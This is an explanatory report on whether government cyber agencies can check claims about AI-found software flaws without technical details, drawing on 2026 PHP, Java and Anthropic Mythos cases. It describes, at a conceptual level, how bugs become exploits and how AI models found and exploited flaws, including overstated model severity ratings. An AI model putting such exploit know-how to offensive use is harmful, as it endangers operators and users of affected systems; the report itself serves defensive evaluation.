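# Can government agencies verify the claimed impact of AI-found software vulnerabilities without the technical details?

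## What is claimed when an AI system finds a flaw, and who has to judge it

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone break its security. During 2026, AI developers and the security firms that work with their models announced serious vulnerabilities in some of the most widely used programs. They usually withheld the details at first so that attackers could not exploit the flaws before a fix existed. Government cyber agencies had to assess these claims, sometimes with little more information than the public had.

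On the evening of 20 October 2026, CERT-EU, the computer emergency team for the European Union's institutions, warned of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of all websites, and said a fix would come out the next afternoon. The only technical details in the warning, *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026), were two identification numbers and a severity score of 9.2 out of 10. CERT-EU cited a short notice from the PHP project and two social media posts. It still told organisations to prepare for an immediate update and, where they could not update, to consider disconnecting their public-facing applications from the internet.

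The PHP project had published little more than that. Redmond (2026), in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*, reported that the project's security team gave the score and the hour of the release, but did not say what the flaws were or which versions of PHP had them. CERT-EU may have privately known more than it could publish. This is hard to tell from outside, because an agency that has promised secrecy will publish much the same advisory as one that knows nothing.

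### The basic terms

One of the two PHP flaws shows what a vulnerability looks like. PHP limits the memory that each web request may use. If a request reached the limit at exactly the wrong moment, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), PHP could leave half-built data behind and later treat it as valid, which corrupted its memory. (The foundation is a non-profit that pays some of the language's developers.)

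An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to do harm. In this case, it is a web request that corrupts the memory in a way that serves the attacker. Defenders worry most about remote code execution, in which an attacker runs their own commands on someone else's machine over a network. In ABC News' *Rush is on to patch AI-discovered software vulnerability* (2026), James Sullivan of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, explained that an attacker who did this to a web server could steal data, alter it, or use the machine to attack others.

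A proof of concept demonstrates that someone can trigger a vulnerability, but it may fall well short of a usable exploit. For example, a picture file that crashes a photo viewer is a proof of concept, while one that makes the viewer install spyware is an exploit. The difference matters a lot in practice. Tests of the Java flaw of November 2026 showed a crash and corrupted data, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Java4Shell Flaw* (2026), while the most publicized danger was remote code execution.

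Each publicly catalogued vulnerability gets a CVE number, so that everyone can be sure they mean the same one. PHP's memory-limit flaw is CVE-2026-109618. The number doesn't show how the flaw works, so both PHP numbers could circulate online for almost a day before the fix without revealing where the flaws were.

The maintainer is the person or group responsible for a piece of software, who must write or approve the fix. Java's maintainer is largely Oracle, a very large company, while PHP's is a small team. Coordinated disclosure is the practice of telling the maintainer about a flaw privately and publishing it only when a fix is ready or a deadline has passed. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that its people and its AI agents find in other organisations' software. The embargo is the agreed period of silence. Under the PHP embargo, companies that package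 the language for their own customers received the patch in advance, on the understanding that they would not release it early.

"Technical details", in what follows, means the location of the flaw, the input that triggers it and any exploit code.

### Who is involved

An AI developer trains the model and may also use it to search for flaws, as security firms do. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that in the PHP case, the security firm Calif found a critical flaw using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and another firm, Wiz, found both flaws independently. These searches can find a very large number of flaws. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the firm found hundreds of bugs in its first week of work with OpenAI's models, in a campaign that spanned 19 open-source projects.

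Maintainers have to judge all of these claims. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and contractors, one of whom reads each report and tries to reproduce the flaw before the team gives a verdict.

National cyber agencies also have a role in judging these claims. In the United States the main one is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which warns the public and can order civilian federal agencies to install a fix by a given date. Britain has the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and the European Union has its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, as well as CERT-EU and the member states' response teams. These agencies did not write the software and, in the cases here, did not find the flaw. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes a five-stage process that OpenAI proposed after the PHP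 case, in which governments join at the third stage. By then maintainers and researchers have confirmed the bug and assessed its impact, and affected companies have had a head start. An agency that joins at that point must decide whether to rely on the existing assessment or redo it.

Access is also uneven among the agencies. Calif worked with agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance limited to the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, before Oracle patched Java, according to TechSpot's *AI is now finding bugs in the code that runs banks* (2026).

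Operators, who run the affected machines, act on what the agencies publish, while the public mostly finds out about a flaw when a website stops working. On 21 October, the European Patent Office, a Finnish job site and Dutch authorities restricted public services, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Flaws Prompt Precautionary Shutdowns Across European Public Services* (2026).

The parties who hold the details also stand to gain from how others see them. OpenAI sells access to the kind of model that found the PHP flaw, and Calif and Wiz sell security work. The PHP Foundation's account of the episode includes an appeal for money from companies that depend on PHP. These interests do not make anyone's statements false. Outsiders could examine the PHP patch as soon as it came out, so they would have quickly exposed an invented flaw. But exaggeration of a flaw's reach or danger is harder to catch, and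 an agency has to allow for it.

### Why the details stay secret

Before a fix exists, publishing a flaw helps attackers more than it helps the people at risk. An attacker needs one method that works, while an operator with the same information can often do little except switch the system off or put a filter in front of it. Attackers are also quick. In Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026), Hido Cohen of the security firm Dream described an attacker who built a working exploit within nine hours of a critical flaw's disclosure.

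OpenAI, quoted by Zorz, says that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability". The PHP episode supports this only in part. Calif mistakenly published a video of its proof of concept at work, and Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that the PHP Foundation blamed the video for speeding up other people's attempts to build one. The foundation checked several of those attempts on the evening before the release and found none that worked, but people had had only that evening to work on them.

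Secrecy also hinders defenders. On one common server set-up, an attacker could use PHP's memory-limit flaw under default settings, before any of the website's own code ran. On another, the known route went through that code. Knowing this on 20 October, operators could have decided which servers to disconnect first. But the maintainers had reason to withhold even this much, because attackers could have used it to choose which servers to try first.

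The case for secrecy weakens once a patch is out, because anyone can compare the old program with the new one and see what changed. The public knew that the PHP flaws would stay secret for less than another day. When a company announces that it has found many other flaws, none of them fixed yet, the public has no date for when the secrecy will end.

### Six claims in one announcement

An announcement that an AI system has found a flaw usually contains at least six claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

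1. The flaw exists. The best evidence is that someone other than the finder, normally the maintainer, has reproduced it. Many reports fail here. Between 1 July and late October the PHP team published 15 CVEs, according to the PHP Foundation, and in the same period it dealt with over 100 other reports that it could not reproduce, had already received from someone else or found to be wrong. (Duplicates may describe real flaws, so the share of false reports is lower than those figures suggest.)

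2. Someone can exploit it. Exploitability means whether, and with how much effort, a person can turn the vulnerability into an exploit under real conditions. An exploit that works on an ordinary installation is strong evidence, and so is a successful attack on a real system. Reports of "active exploitation" need a closer look, since CISA uses the phrase for attempted as well as successful attacks, as Greig (2026), in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*, notes. A flaw can also be known for a long time without this claim being true of it as far as anyone can show. PHP's developers saw the first signs of the memory-limit problem in 2024 and found no concrete way to use it.

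3. It has a given severity. Severity is how much harm a vulnerability could do and how easily, usually as a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The evidence consists of the facts that go into the score, such as whether the attacker needs a password. PHP's flaws scored 9.2. Oracle gave the Java flaw 8.1, as Greig (2026), in *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug*, reports, although CISA warned of remote code execution in both cases.

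4. It affects a given number of systems. Internet scans and operators' own inventories bear on this, provided they record versions and settings. Popularity is a poor substitute. Wiz wrote of "70 percent of the Internet affected", a line that Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*, quotes, and which takes PHP's estimated share of websites as the share at risk. A scan-based estimate that Greig cites found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, with no confirmation that any given one was vulnerable. The two figures do not even count the same thing, because one address can host many websites.

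5. An AI found it, and before any attacker did. Records of the model's work and the maintainer's dated correspondence would bear on who found it. So would the credits in public vulnerability records: the database of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, has four advisories that credit an OpenAI model by name. Credit is often shared, though. Calif and OpenAI both reported the cause of the memory-limit flaw on 11 August 2026, some two years after a human developer had noticed the first signs. Whether attackers got there earlier is a separate matter, and the evidence would be old server logs with no trace of an attack. OpenAI claimed only that AI appeared to have been first.

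6. There are many more like it. OpenAI said of the PHP flaws that it had already found several other significant ones. Luta Security, a firm that specialises in vulnerability disclosure, put the haul from Anthropic's Mythos model at more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, found by roughly 50 partners. An outsider could check a random sample of such a collection, or wait and count the fixes that maintainers eventually publish.

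A flaw's claimed impact consists of its exploitability, its severity and the number of systems it affects. How strongly an agency should warn depends on this impact, and a patch alone confirms very little of it. When PHP's maintainers released their fix, they established beyond reasonable doubt that the flaws existed, but they did not show how many of the world's websites an attacker could take over.

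### What "verify" can mean

Whether agencies can verify the claimed impact of AI-found vulnerabilities without the technical details depends on what they are trying to achieve, and people use "verify" to mean at least three different things.

An agency may try to confirm a claim, either by reproducing the result or by inspecting the work of someone who has. Or it may try to bound the claim, which means showing that the truth lies above or below some limit. A crash that anyone can reproduce establishes a minimum level of harm. A complete count of servers running PHP would establish the maximum number affected, though real counts miss machines that do not reveal what they run. Some claims can only be bounded. No one can inspect the logs of every server on the internet, so the claim that no attacker found the flaw first will always rest on the logs that somebody did inspect.

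The least demanding aim is to decide whether a claim is credible enough to act on. This depends on how likely the claim is to be true, the possible harm, and the step the agency is considering. Asking organisations to locate their PHP servers and keep staff on hand for an update takes some working hours, so a fairly weak claim from a source with a good record is enough. Asking them to disconnect those servers requires a stronger claim because it closes public services. CERT-EU gave both pieces of advice in the same advisory, on the same evidence, but attached a condition to the more disruptive one. Japan's government took parts of some websites offline although it had no reports of damage from attacks on PHP. Its chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said this was "just to be safe", according to ABC News.

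## What can be checked at each level of access

An agency may hold much more than CERT-EU published about PHP, up to a complete report with a working exploit. Each further piece of information settles some of the six claims and does nothing for the others. Six levels of access cover most cases:

- Level 0: a public announcement.
- Level 1: a private summary that names the product and the affected versions.
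- Level 2: a demonstration, in which agency staff watch an attack succeed without learning how it works.
- Level 3: the patch or the fixed program, which the agency can compare with the old version.
- Level 4: an input that triggers the flaw, such as a file that crashes a program, which the agency can run for itself.
- Level 5: the full report, with the flaw's location, its cause and a working exploit.

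An agency without the technical details has to work from announcements, summaries and demonstrations, none of which contain those details. It may also skip levels. For example, agencies often get a patch without having seen a demonstration.

The table below shows which claims the agency could confirm or bound for itself at each level. "Unknown" means the agency has only the announcer's word. From level 2 down, each row assumes the agency knows the product and versions but has nothing else from the rows above.

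| What the agency holds | The flaw exists | Someone can exploit it | Severity | Number of systems affected | An AI found it, before any attacker | There are many more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Public announcement | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown (bounded if it names the product) | Unknown | Unknown |
| 1. Private summary | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Bounded | Unknown | Unknown |
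| 2. Demonstration | Confirmed (if the agency set up the machine) | Bounded | Bounded | Bounded | Unknown | Unknown |
| 3. Patch or fixed program | Confirmed (as a bug) | Unknown | Bounded | Bounded | Unknown | Unknown |
| 4. Triggering input | Confirmed (as a bug) | Bounded | Bounded | Bounded | Bounded | Unknown |
| 5. Full report with exploit | Confirmed | Confirmed | Bounded | Bounded | Bounded | Unknown |

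### The less obvious cells

How much a demonstration proves depends on who set up the machine, because a presenter who supplies it could have weakened it beforehand or installed an outdated program. If agency staff install the current version themselves and then watch someone take over the machine, they have little reason to doubt that the flaw is real. They still do not know how long the attack took to develop or whether it works on machines with other settings, so they can only put bounds on the flaw's exploitability and severity.

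A patch is good evidence of a bug but poor evidence that anyone could have exploited it, since maintainers fix many bugs that have no effect on security. Reading the code can also make a flaw look more or less exploitable than it is. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model found. One was in FFmpeg, a program that many online services use to process video. It could corrupt memory and had gone unnoticed for 16 years, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. The other, in the FreeBSD operating system, could easily have passed for unexploitable because a standard protection should have blocked the attack. They learned that the protection didn't cover that part of the program only because the model had tried to write an exploit, which succeeded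 and gave an outsider full control of the server.

An agency with skilled staff can sometimes use a patch to work out an input that triggers the flaw. It can then confirm that the flaw does at least some harm, such as causing a crash.

Even a full report leaves some room for disagreement about severity. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) describes a flaw in MinIO, a data storage program. Mythos rated it critical, an outside security firm rated it high, and MinIO's maintainers settled on medium. An attacker would need a powerful administrator credential to exploit it, and could then only read data. How much these limits reduce the danger depends on how people run the software, which maintainers tend to know better than anyone who has only the code.

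The number of affected systems can still only be bounded, for a similar reason. A report can establish which versions and settings are vulnerable, but it doesn't include how many operators use them.

An agency can never fully confirm that an AI found a vulnerability before any attacker did, because the evidence is limited to the server logs that someone has searched. At levels 4 and 5, the agency at least knows what an attack would look like in those logs.

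The last column is "unknown" in every row because each row concerns one flaw, and even a perfect report on one vulnerability is no evidence about the next thousand. An agency that checked a random sample would need level 4 or 5 access to each flaw in it. When Anthropic announced Mythos, the most important part of its claim was about the whole collection of flaws.

### The Mythos announcement

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model. It had decided not to release the model to the public because of the model's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities. On the same day it launched Project Glasswing, which gave the model to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft so that they could secure important software first (Anthropic, 2026).

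Carlini and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, published the technical account that day. They wrote that Mythos could find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, and that it found almost all of them with no human help after the first instruction. The oldest so far was a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They also claimed thousands more high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. They withheld the details because over 99% of what the model had found was still unpatched, and acknowledged that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify".

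Outsiders had uneven access. For a few patched flaws, including the ones in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and FreeBSD, they could read a full technical description and examine the fix. An independent research company had also exploited the FreeBSD flaw with an older Anthropic model and some human guidance, which is about the strongest public confirmation possible. For nearly everything else, outsiders had only the announcement, often without a product name. One unnamed product was a virtual machine monitor, the software that cloud providers use to keep their customers' machines apart. The claim about "every major web browser" fell entirely into this group, because none of the browser exploits had a patch yet.

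Carlini and colleagues reported several failures. Mythos could crash the machine running the virtual machine monitor but could not produce a working exploit. It also found many flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them. It did succeed with attacks that require an ordinary account on the machine. Reporting these failures makes the rest of the account somewhat more credible, since Anthropic had no commercial reason to include them. The failures also show that Mythos did not produce thousands of exploits from the "thousands of vulnerabilities" it found.

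The first of Anthropic's two substitutes for the missing details was a set of more than a dozen hash commitments, short fingerprints of secret documents that would later prove the documents had existed in April and had not changed since. Anthropic promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw it described. A fingerprint is not evidence that the document is correct, and these documents covered only a tiny part of the thousands of vulnerabilities claimed.

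The second was a review of 198 of the model's reports by professional security contractors. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if this held for the remaining findings, there would be over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity.

Anthropic hired the contractors and chose which bugs they saw, and its stated practice was to send them the most severe ones. The 89% is therefore evidence about the findings that Anthropic considered its best. A random sample of 198 would have been precise enough for most purposes, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. "Within one level" is also a lenient test, because a flaw downgraded from high to medium passes it, and that downgrade can decide whether an operator patches immediately or next month.

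### Who in government had access

Axios' *Scoop* reported that in April CISA, the US agency that warns the public about software vulnerabilities, was not among the more than 40 organisations to which Anthropic had given Mythos, although Anthropic had briefed it on what the model could do. The National Security Agency was using Mythos, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was reportedly testing it. CISA had also lost more than a third of its workforce by then, but Axios could not establish whether the turmoil there had anything to do with its lack of access.

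Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, emailed Cabinet departments in April about preparations for using Mythos. According to a Bloomberg story in the Miami Herald, the email did not promise access or give a date. On 28 April Barbaccia said that no federal agency had deployed the model yet, which seems to conflict with the reports about the National Security Agency unless "deployed" excludes testing. In CyberScoop's *Federal CIO cautious on Anthropic’s Mythos despite planned rollout* (2026), Barbaccia said that "the jury is still out" on how well the model would do against a network with human defenders and alarms. He called the evaluations he had seen "laboratory learnings". He also distinguished between a flaw exploitable for a few nanoseconds while a computer starts up and one that attackers would use in practice.

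Barbaccia was talking about the model's abilities, and access to a model is different from access to its findings. The British government's AI Security Institute had access to the model in April and ran its own tests. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the institute found the model more capable than earlier ones but unable to attack well-defended networks reliably on its own. The tests provided independent evidence that made Anthropic's general claim more plausible, but they did not confirm any particular browser flaw.

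With the model, CISA could have searched the same programs and perhaps found some of the same flaws. An unnamed source in Washington Technology's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026) pointed out that CISA's staff would then have had to check the results themselves. CISA had neither the model nor the findings, so apart from its briefing, it was at level 0 for most of the announcement. By the summer it was using Mythos on government code, according to CPO Magazine's *Inside Sources Claim CISA is Using Mythos to Find Security Vulnerabilities*.

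### The record since April

Anthropic has since published a dashboard with running totals for the open-source programs it scans (Anthropic, 2026, last updated 2 November). A "candidate" is anything the model flagged, before any human looked at it.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
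| Reviewed but not confirmed | 174 | 367 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

These figures largely support the claim that the model finds real bugs. Six security firms reproduced the findings and rejected few of them. However, Anthropic engaged the firms, and about five in six candidates have had no outside review. Echo, a software security company, cautioned in the summer that the reviewed findings were unlikely to be a random sample, Help Net Security reports. Anthropic's dashboard shows that critical and high-severity findings get priority, so the 94.2% may not hold for the rest.

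Anthropic's definition of a confirmed finding is also broad. It includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because the faulty code is normally unreachable. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one.

On 26 August the dashboard had 5,008 reviewed findings and 4,576 confirmed ones, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). By November the confirmation rate had risen, with 1,433 more confirmed findings but only 1,368 more reviewed ones. At least 65 findings that had earlier failed review must therefore have been confirmed later or dropped from the count. There may be a good reason, such as a second look at doubtful cases. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains why three other totals fell in November, but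 does not mention this change.

The severity ratings have proved much less accurate than the sample of 198 suggested. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, covers 1,752 findings that Mythos had rated high or critical and that reviewers then assessed. Of these, 165 were not real vulnerabilities and another 493 were real but less severe. The remaining 62.4% were real and of high or critical severity. The April figure measured exact agreement on the severity level, which is slightly different, but it implied that at most 11% of ratings would change.

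Echo found a larger gap when it compared Mythos's ratings with independent scores and maintainers' own assessments for 27 flaws that already had public CVE numbers. Fourteen of the 27 ratings were wrong, 13 of them too high. Mythos had rated eight of the flaws critical, and the comparison supported only one of those ratings. The sample is small, and flaws that maintainers patch early may not be typical, but these were some of the few ratings that people outside Anthropic's review process could check.

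An agency that had accepted the April ratings would have overestimated how many of the flaws were urgent. It would still have been right that there were many serious flaws, since more than a thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity had been through review by late May.

In April, Anthropic planned to have professionals validate every report before a maintainer saw it, and promised to announce any change to that plan. By November, it had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without that independent check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for everything. Anthropic labels these reports as possibly containing false positives, but its dashboard's headline refers to 5,087 disclosed "vulnerabilities". In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic attributes the backlog to being "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these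 findings".

### Counting the fixes

In April, fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities had been patched. By November, 1.7% had been, or 12% of those reported to maintainers. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, who has followed the programme since its launch, counts even fewer fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) puts the number at 217 and calls the result "a staggering failure".

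Besides the dashboard totals, Anthropic keeps a ledger with one hash commitment for each finding that it has reported or plans to report. The public sees only the hash and a date until Anthropic reports the finding to the maintainer. The severity ratings appear after that, and the project's name appears when the disclosure period ends. The ledger marks 217 entries as fixed, while the dashboard counts 629 patches that Anthropic knows of. The higher number is the better estimate of repairs, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

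*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reads too much into the ledger. It subtracts duplicates and withdrawn entries from the ledger's total of 7,349 and describes the remaining 5,276 as validated vulnerabilities, but most of those are reports that went to maintainers without outside review.

Garrity's point about duplicates is stronger. Between September and November, the number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 to about 1,650, more than a fifth of the ledger. In each case, Anthropic committed to a finding and later realised that it was the same bug as another of its own findings. If the unreviewed candidates contain duplicates at anything like this rate, 37,966 is considerably higher than the number of separate bugs.

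Other people already knew about some of the bugs. Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, found several entries in June where the patch appeared to be older than Anthropic's report. In one case, the security firm AISLE had found a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. This shows that others could find such flaws at about the same time, and those others may have included attackers. AISLE also uses AI, so the case does not count against the claim that AI systems can find these flaws.

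Garrity has also made the most independent check on the size of the collection, by searching public vulnerability records for flaws credited to Anthropic. By November he had found 442 with CVE numbers, about 0.5% of all CVEs published in 2026. Attackers had used two of the 442. He takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but the evidence is weak. Successful disclosure should also make attacks rare, because flaws become public only when a patch is ready.

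None of these counts covers the ten thousand or more serious flaws that Anthropic's partners had reportedly found by May, mostly in their own software. Some partners have published results. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one release of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, and as the maintainer it was in a position to judge them. For most of the partners' findings, an agency still has only a total.

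EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for high- and critical-severity flaws from January 2027, which may shorten the wait for outsiders. The period starts only when a maintainer receives a report, so the change will not help outsiders check candidate flaws that nobody has reviewed or reported.

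### What curl's maintainers received

The maintainers of curl, a data transfer program used in phones, cars and servers, have published unusually complete accounts of the reports they received from Anthropic's models. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, accepted an offer of access to Mythos and signed a contract, but never received access. Someone else scanned curl with Mythos and sent him the report on 6 May.

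The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of review, curl's security team judged only one of them to be a vulnerability, of low severity (Stenberg, 2026, *curl up 2026 summary*). Three of the others were behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and the fourth was a bug with no effect on security. The report also described about twenty ordinary bugs, nearly all of them real. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing", but he rated AI tools well above older kinds of code analysis.

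Results from one program are limited evidence, and new flaws were hard to find in curl. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes there in the preceding months, so the easier flaws were gone. Mozilla had a very different experience with Firefox.

A larger batch of 45 claimed vulnerabilities arrived on 5 November, after curl had joined OSS Scanner, a free service for open-source projects. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) states that these reports go out without human review. Most included an input to reproduce the problem, so curl's team was working at level 4 or better. The model had rated one of the vulnerabilities medium and the rest low. According to Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the team accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as "just bugs". Three were not bugs, and the last was completely wrong, with a proposed fix that would have created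 the weakness it was meant to remove.

The model had found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases (91%) and a vulnerability in five (11%). Part of the difference arises because curl had recently become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability, but the same ambiguity between bugs and vulnerabilities affects any total that an agency might rely on. Maintainers fix ordinary bugs too, and curl's team had dealt with most of the 41 problems by the time Stenberg wrote. Anthropic counts a finding as patched when a fix lands after its report, so a growing number of patches can include bugs that the maintainers never considered a security risk.

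## Showing that a flaw can really be exploited

Most of the real bugs that Anthropic's scanner found in curl were not vulnerabilities. A bug endangers security only if an attacker can reach it, control what happens when it goes wrong, and get past the defences around it. Proof that a bug exists therefore does not establish its impact. Evidence of impact usually builds in six steps: suspicious code, a crash, control over the damage, an exploit in a laboratory, an exploit against a normal system, and attacks by real attackers.

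### From suspicious code to a real attack

Many vulnerabilities start as code that looks wrong. For example, a program might copy text from a web form into memory without checking its length. This could be harmless if an earlier part of the program rejects long texts, or if nothing a visitor types reaches that line. To find out, an evaluator needs the source code and someone who knows how the rest of the program behaves.

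The next step is to produce an input that makes the program misbehave, usually by crashing it. Daubois asks people who report PHP flaws for the smallest script that triggers the problem, along with the PHP version, operating system and build options. PHP's security team then runs the script on builds with sanitizers, tools that detect misuse of memory as it happens. Without them, the program may keep running and crash somewhere unrelated. Many reports fail at this step because the crash depends on unusual settings. Daubois writes that a crash that appears on only one custom build "doesn't tell us much about the PHP you deploy". A crash on ordinary builds already does some harm, since an attacker who can repeat it may be able to keep a website offline.

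To do more than crash a program, an attacker needs some control over what goes wrong in its memory. In the second of PHP's October flaws, CVE-2026-109619, a fatal error at the wrong point could leave PHP with a reference to memory that had belonged to an earlier request, according to the PHP Foundation. A later request could then use that memory. PHP would probably crash if the memory held random data, but an attacker who had managed to put their own data there could begin to control what the program does. Attackers often fail at this because they can change only a few bytes or can't get the timing right. To test whether an attacker could gain control, an evaluator needs the input that triggers the flaw, a specialist and possibly weeks of work.

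An attacker with only partial control of a server could still do great damage without running a command. *PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026), the security firm Wiz's account of the PHP flaws, describes reading a server's memory remotely without logging in. That memory may contain passwords and other people's data.

A laboratory exploit shows that someone can turn this control into an attack under favourable conditions. The researcher chooses the machine, can inspect its memory and can restart after every failure. Tzadik and colleagues had to combine several flaws and use repeated testing and debugging to adapt their exploit to each target's memory layout. An exploit tuned to one machine may fail on another. An evaluator can rerun the exploit or watch someone else do so, but needs to know how the test machine differs from an ordinary one.

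Ordinary machines have more defences. Modern operating systems place a program's data at unpredictable addresses and try to stop data from running as code, and many websites sit behind a firewall that filters out suspicious requests. These defences stop some exploits that work in a laboratory, but the FreeBSD flaw that Mythos found shows that experts can also overestimate them. A fair test therefore runs on fresh installations with the settings that operators use, preferably in several common combinations.

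The last step is evidence that attackers have used the flaw, which can come from server logs, a compromised machine or the attackers' own tools. Logs are easy to misread because failed attempts also leave traces and a researcher's test can look like an attack. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit PHP four days before the patches came out, and Greig reports that the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare also saw attempts. These records don't show that any attempt succeeded. Amazon's record also doesn't show that an attacker found the flaws before the researchers did, since the attempt came two months after the first reports to PHP.

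An agency can check the first five of the six steps at once, without the technical details, by having the flaw successfully demonstrated on a normal machine that its own staff have set up.

Ruling out an attack is much harder. If specialists try to write an exploit and fail, the agency learns only that those people could not do it in the time they had. An evaluator can sometimes show that a flaw is harmless, for example because no outside input reaches the faulty code, but this requires access to the code. An agency without the details can therefore rarely confirm that a flaw is harmless, though it may be able to confirm that one is dangerous.

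### The PHP flaw that experts underrated

PHP's memory-limit flaw, CVE-2026-109618, remained a suspicion for about two years because nobody could turn it into an attack.

Calif's *php2shell* traces the general idea to 2004, when the researcher Stefan Esser found a way to attack PHP through its memory limit. He withheld the exploit because he considered the flaw too critical. Two companies that sold exploits later developed their own and also kept them private. In 2020 someone reported to the PHP project that certain long variables could make PHP run out of memory and leave temporary files behind. The report seemed harmless and attracted little attention.

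In 2024 PHP had its first external security audit in years. The security firm Quarkslab spent two months reviewing code by hand and testing the running program, according to the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025). The budget was too small to cover everything, so the auditors focused on the most critical parts. heise online's *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities* reports that they found 27 vulnerabilities.

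Accounts differ on who noticed the memory-limit problem. Calif writes that the auditors rediscovered it. The PHP Foundation credits a developer it had contracted, who saw the first signs while fixing another problem found in the audit. The foundation is probably right, since the developer was working for it at the time.

PHP's developers had the code and a theory of how an attack might work but found no concrete way to carry one out, so they gave priority to findings with clear effects. The flaw was also hard to fix. The security team drafted several solutions, but each risked breaking existing programs, giving attackers a new way to knock servers offline, or forcing changes on many extensions that other people maintained. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a solution, so the work stalled and restarted over months. The foundation has since called the delay "a structural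 failure" and blames both the team's decision-making and its lack of resources.

Calif began its own audit of PHP on 30 July 2026 as part of OpenAI's programme, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not expect to find anything critical, because others had already searched PHP extensively with AI. The PHP project itself had used Mythos earlier in the year. Calif had also looked for a different kind of flaw in PHP some months before and found nothing exploitable by default.

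This time Calif's researchers started from questions about Esser's old findings. Within days they had the pieces of an attack on WordPress, a popular program for building websites. They kept looking for better variants and found two that gave reliable exploits on two common server set-ups. On 11 August Calif reported to PHP that an attacker could use the flaw to execute code remotely.

OpenAI reported the same root cause on the same day, and Wiz reported further ways to attack it on 24 August. The PHP Foundation describes OpenAI's discovery as independent, but Wiz's work is the better outside check because Calif was using OpenAI's model in OpenAI's programme. Tzadik and colleagues used the memory-limit flaw to take over installations of WordPress and two similar programs, Drupal and Joomla, without logging in. They did the same to Drupal and WordPress with the other flaw.

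They also argue that the exploit was at the edge of what human researchers could have managed, and that AI models let them adapt it to several applications within hours. Wiz benefits if people think AI has made attacks much easier, but the timing somewhat supports the argument. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* notes that researchers with AI needed two weeks to exploit a bug that had stumped human developers for two years. The comparison is a little unfair to the developers, because they also had to maintain the programming language, while Calif's researchers were trying to break it and knew about the attack from 2004.

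The August reports made the flaw PHP's top priority. The fix came out ten weeks later, even though it required major changes to PHP's engine. The team had faced the same difficult choices in 2024. By 2026 it had more paid help, which must have made a difference, but the foundation credits the reports with making the full impact clear.

This case shows that technical details may be of little use without an exploit. If CISA had received everything PHP's developers knew in 2024, it would probably have underrated the flaw too. It would have learned more from a live demonstration in August 2026, even with no explanation of how the attack worked. Full verification requires both the details and people with the skill and time to attempt an attack, and they may still fail.

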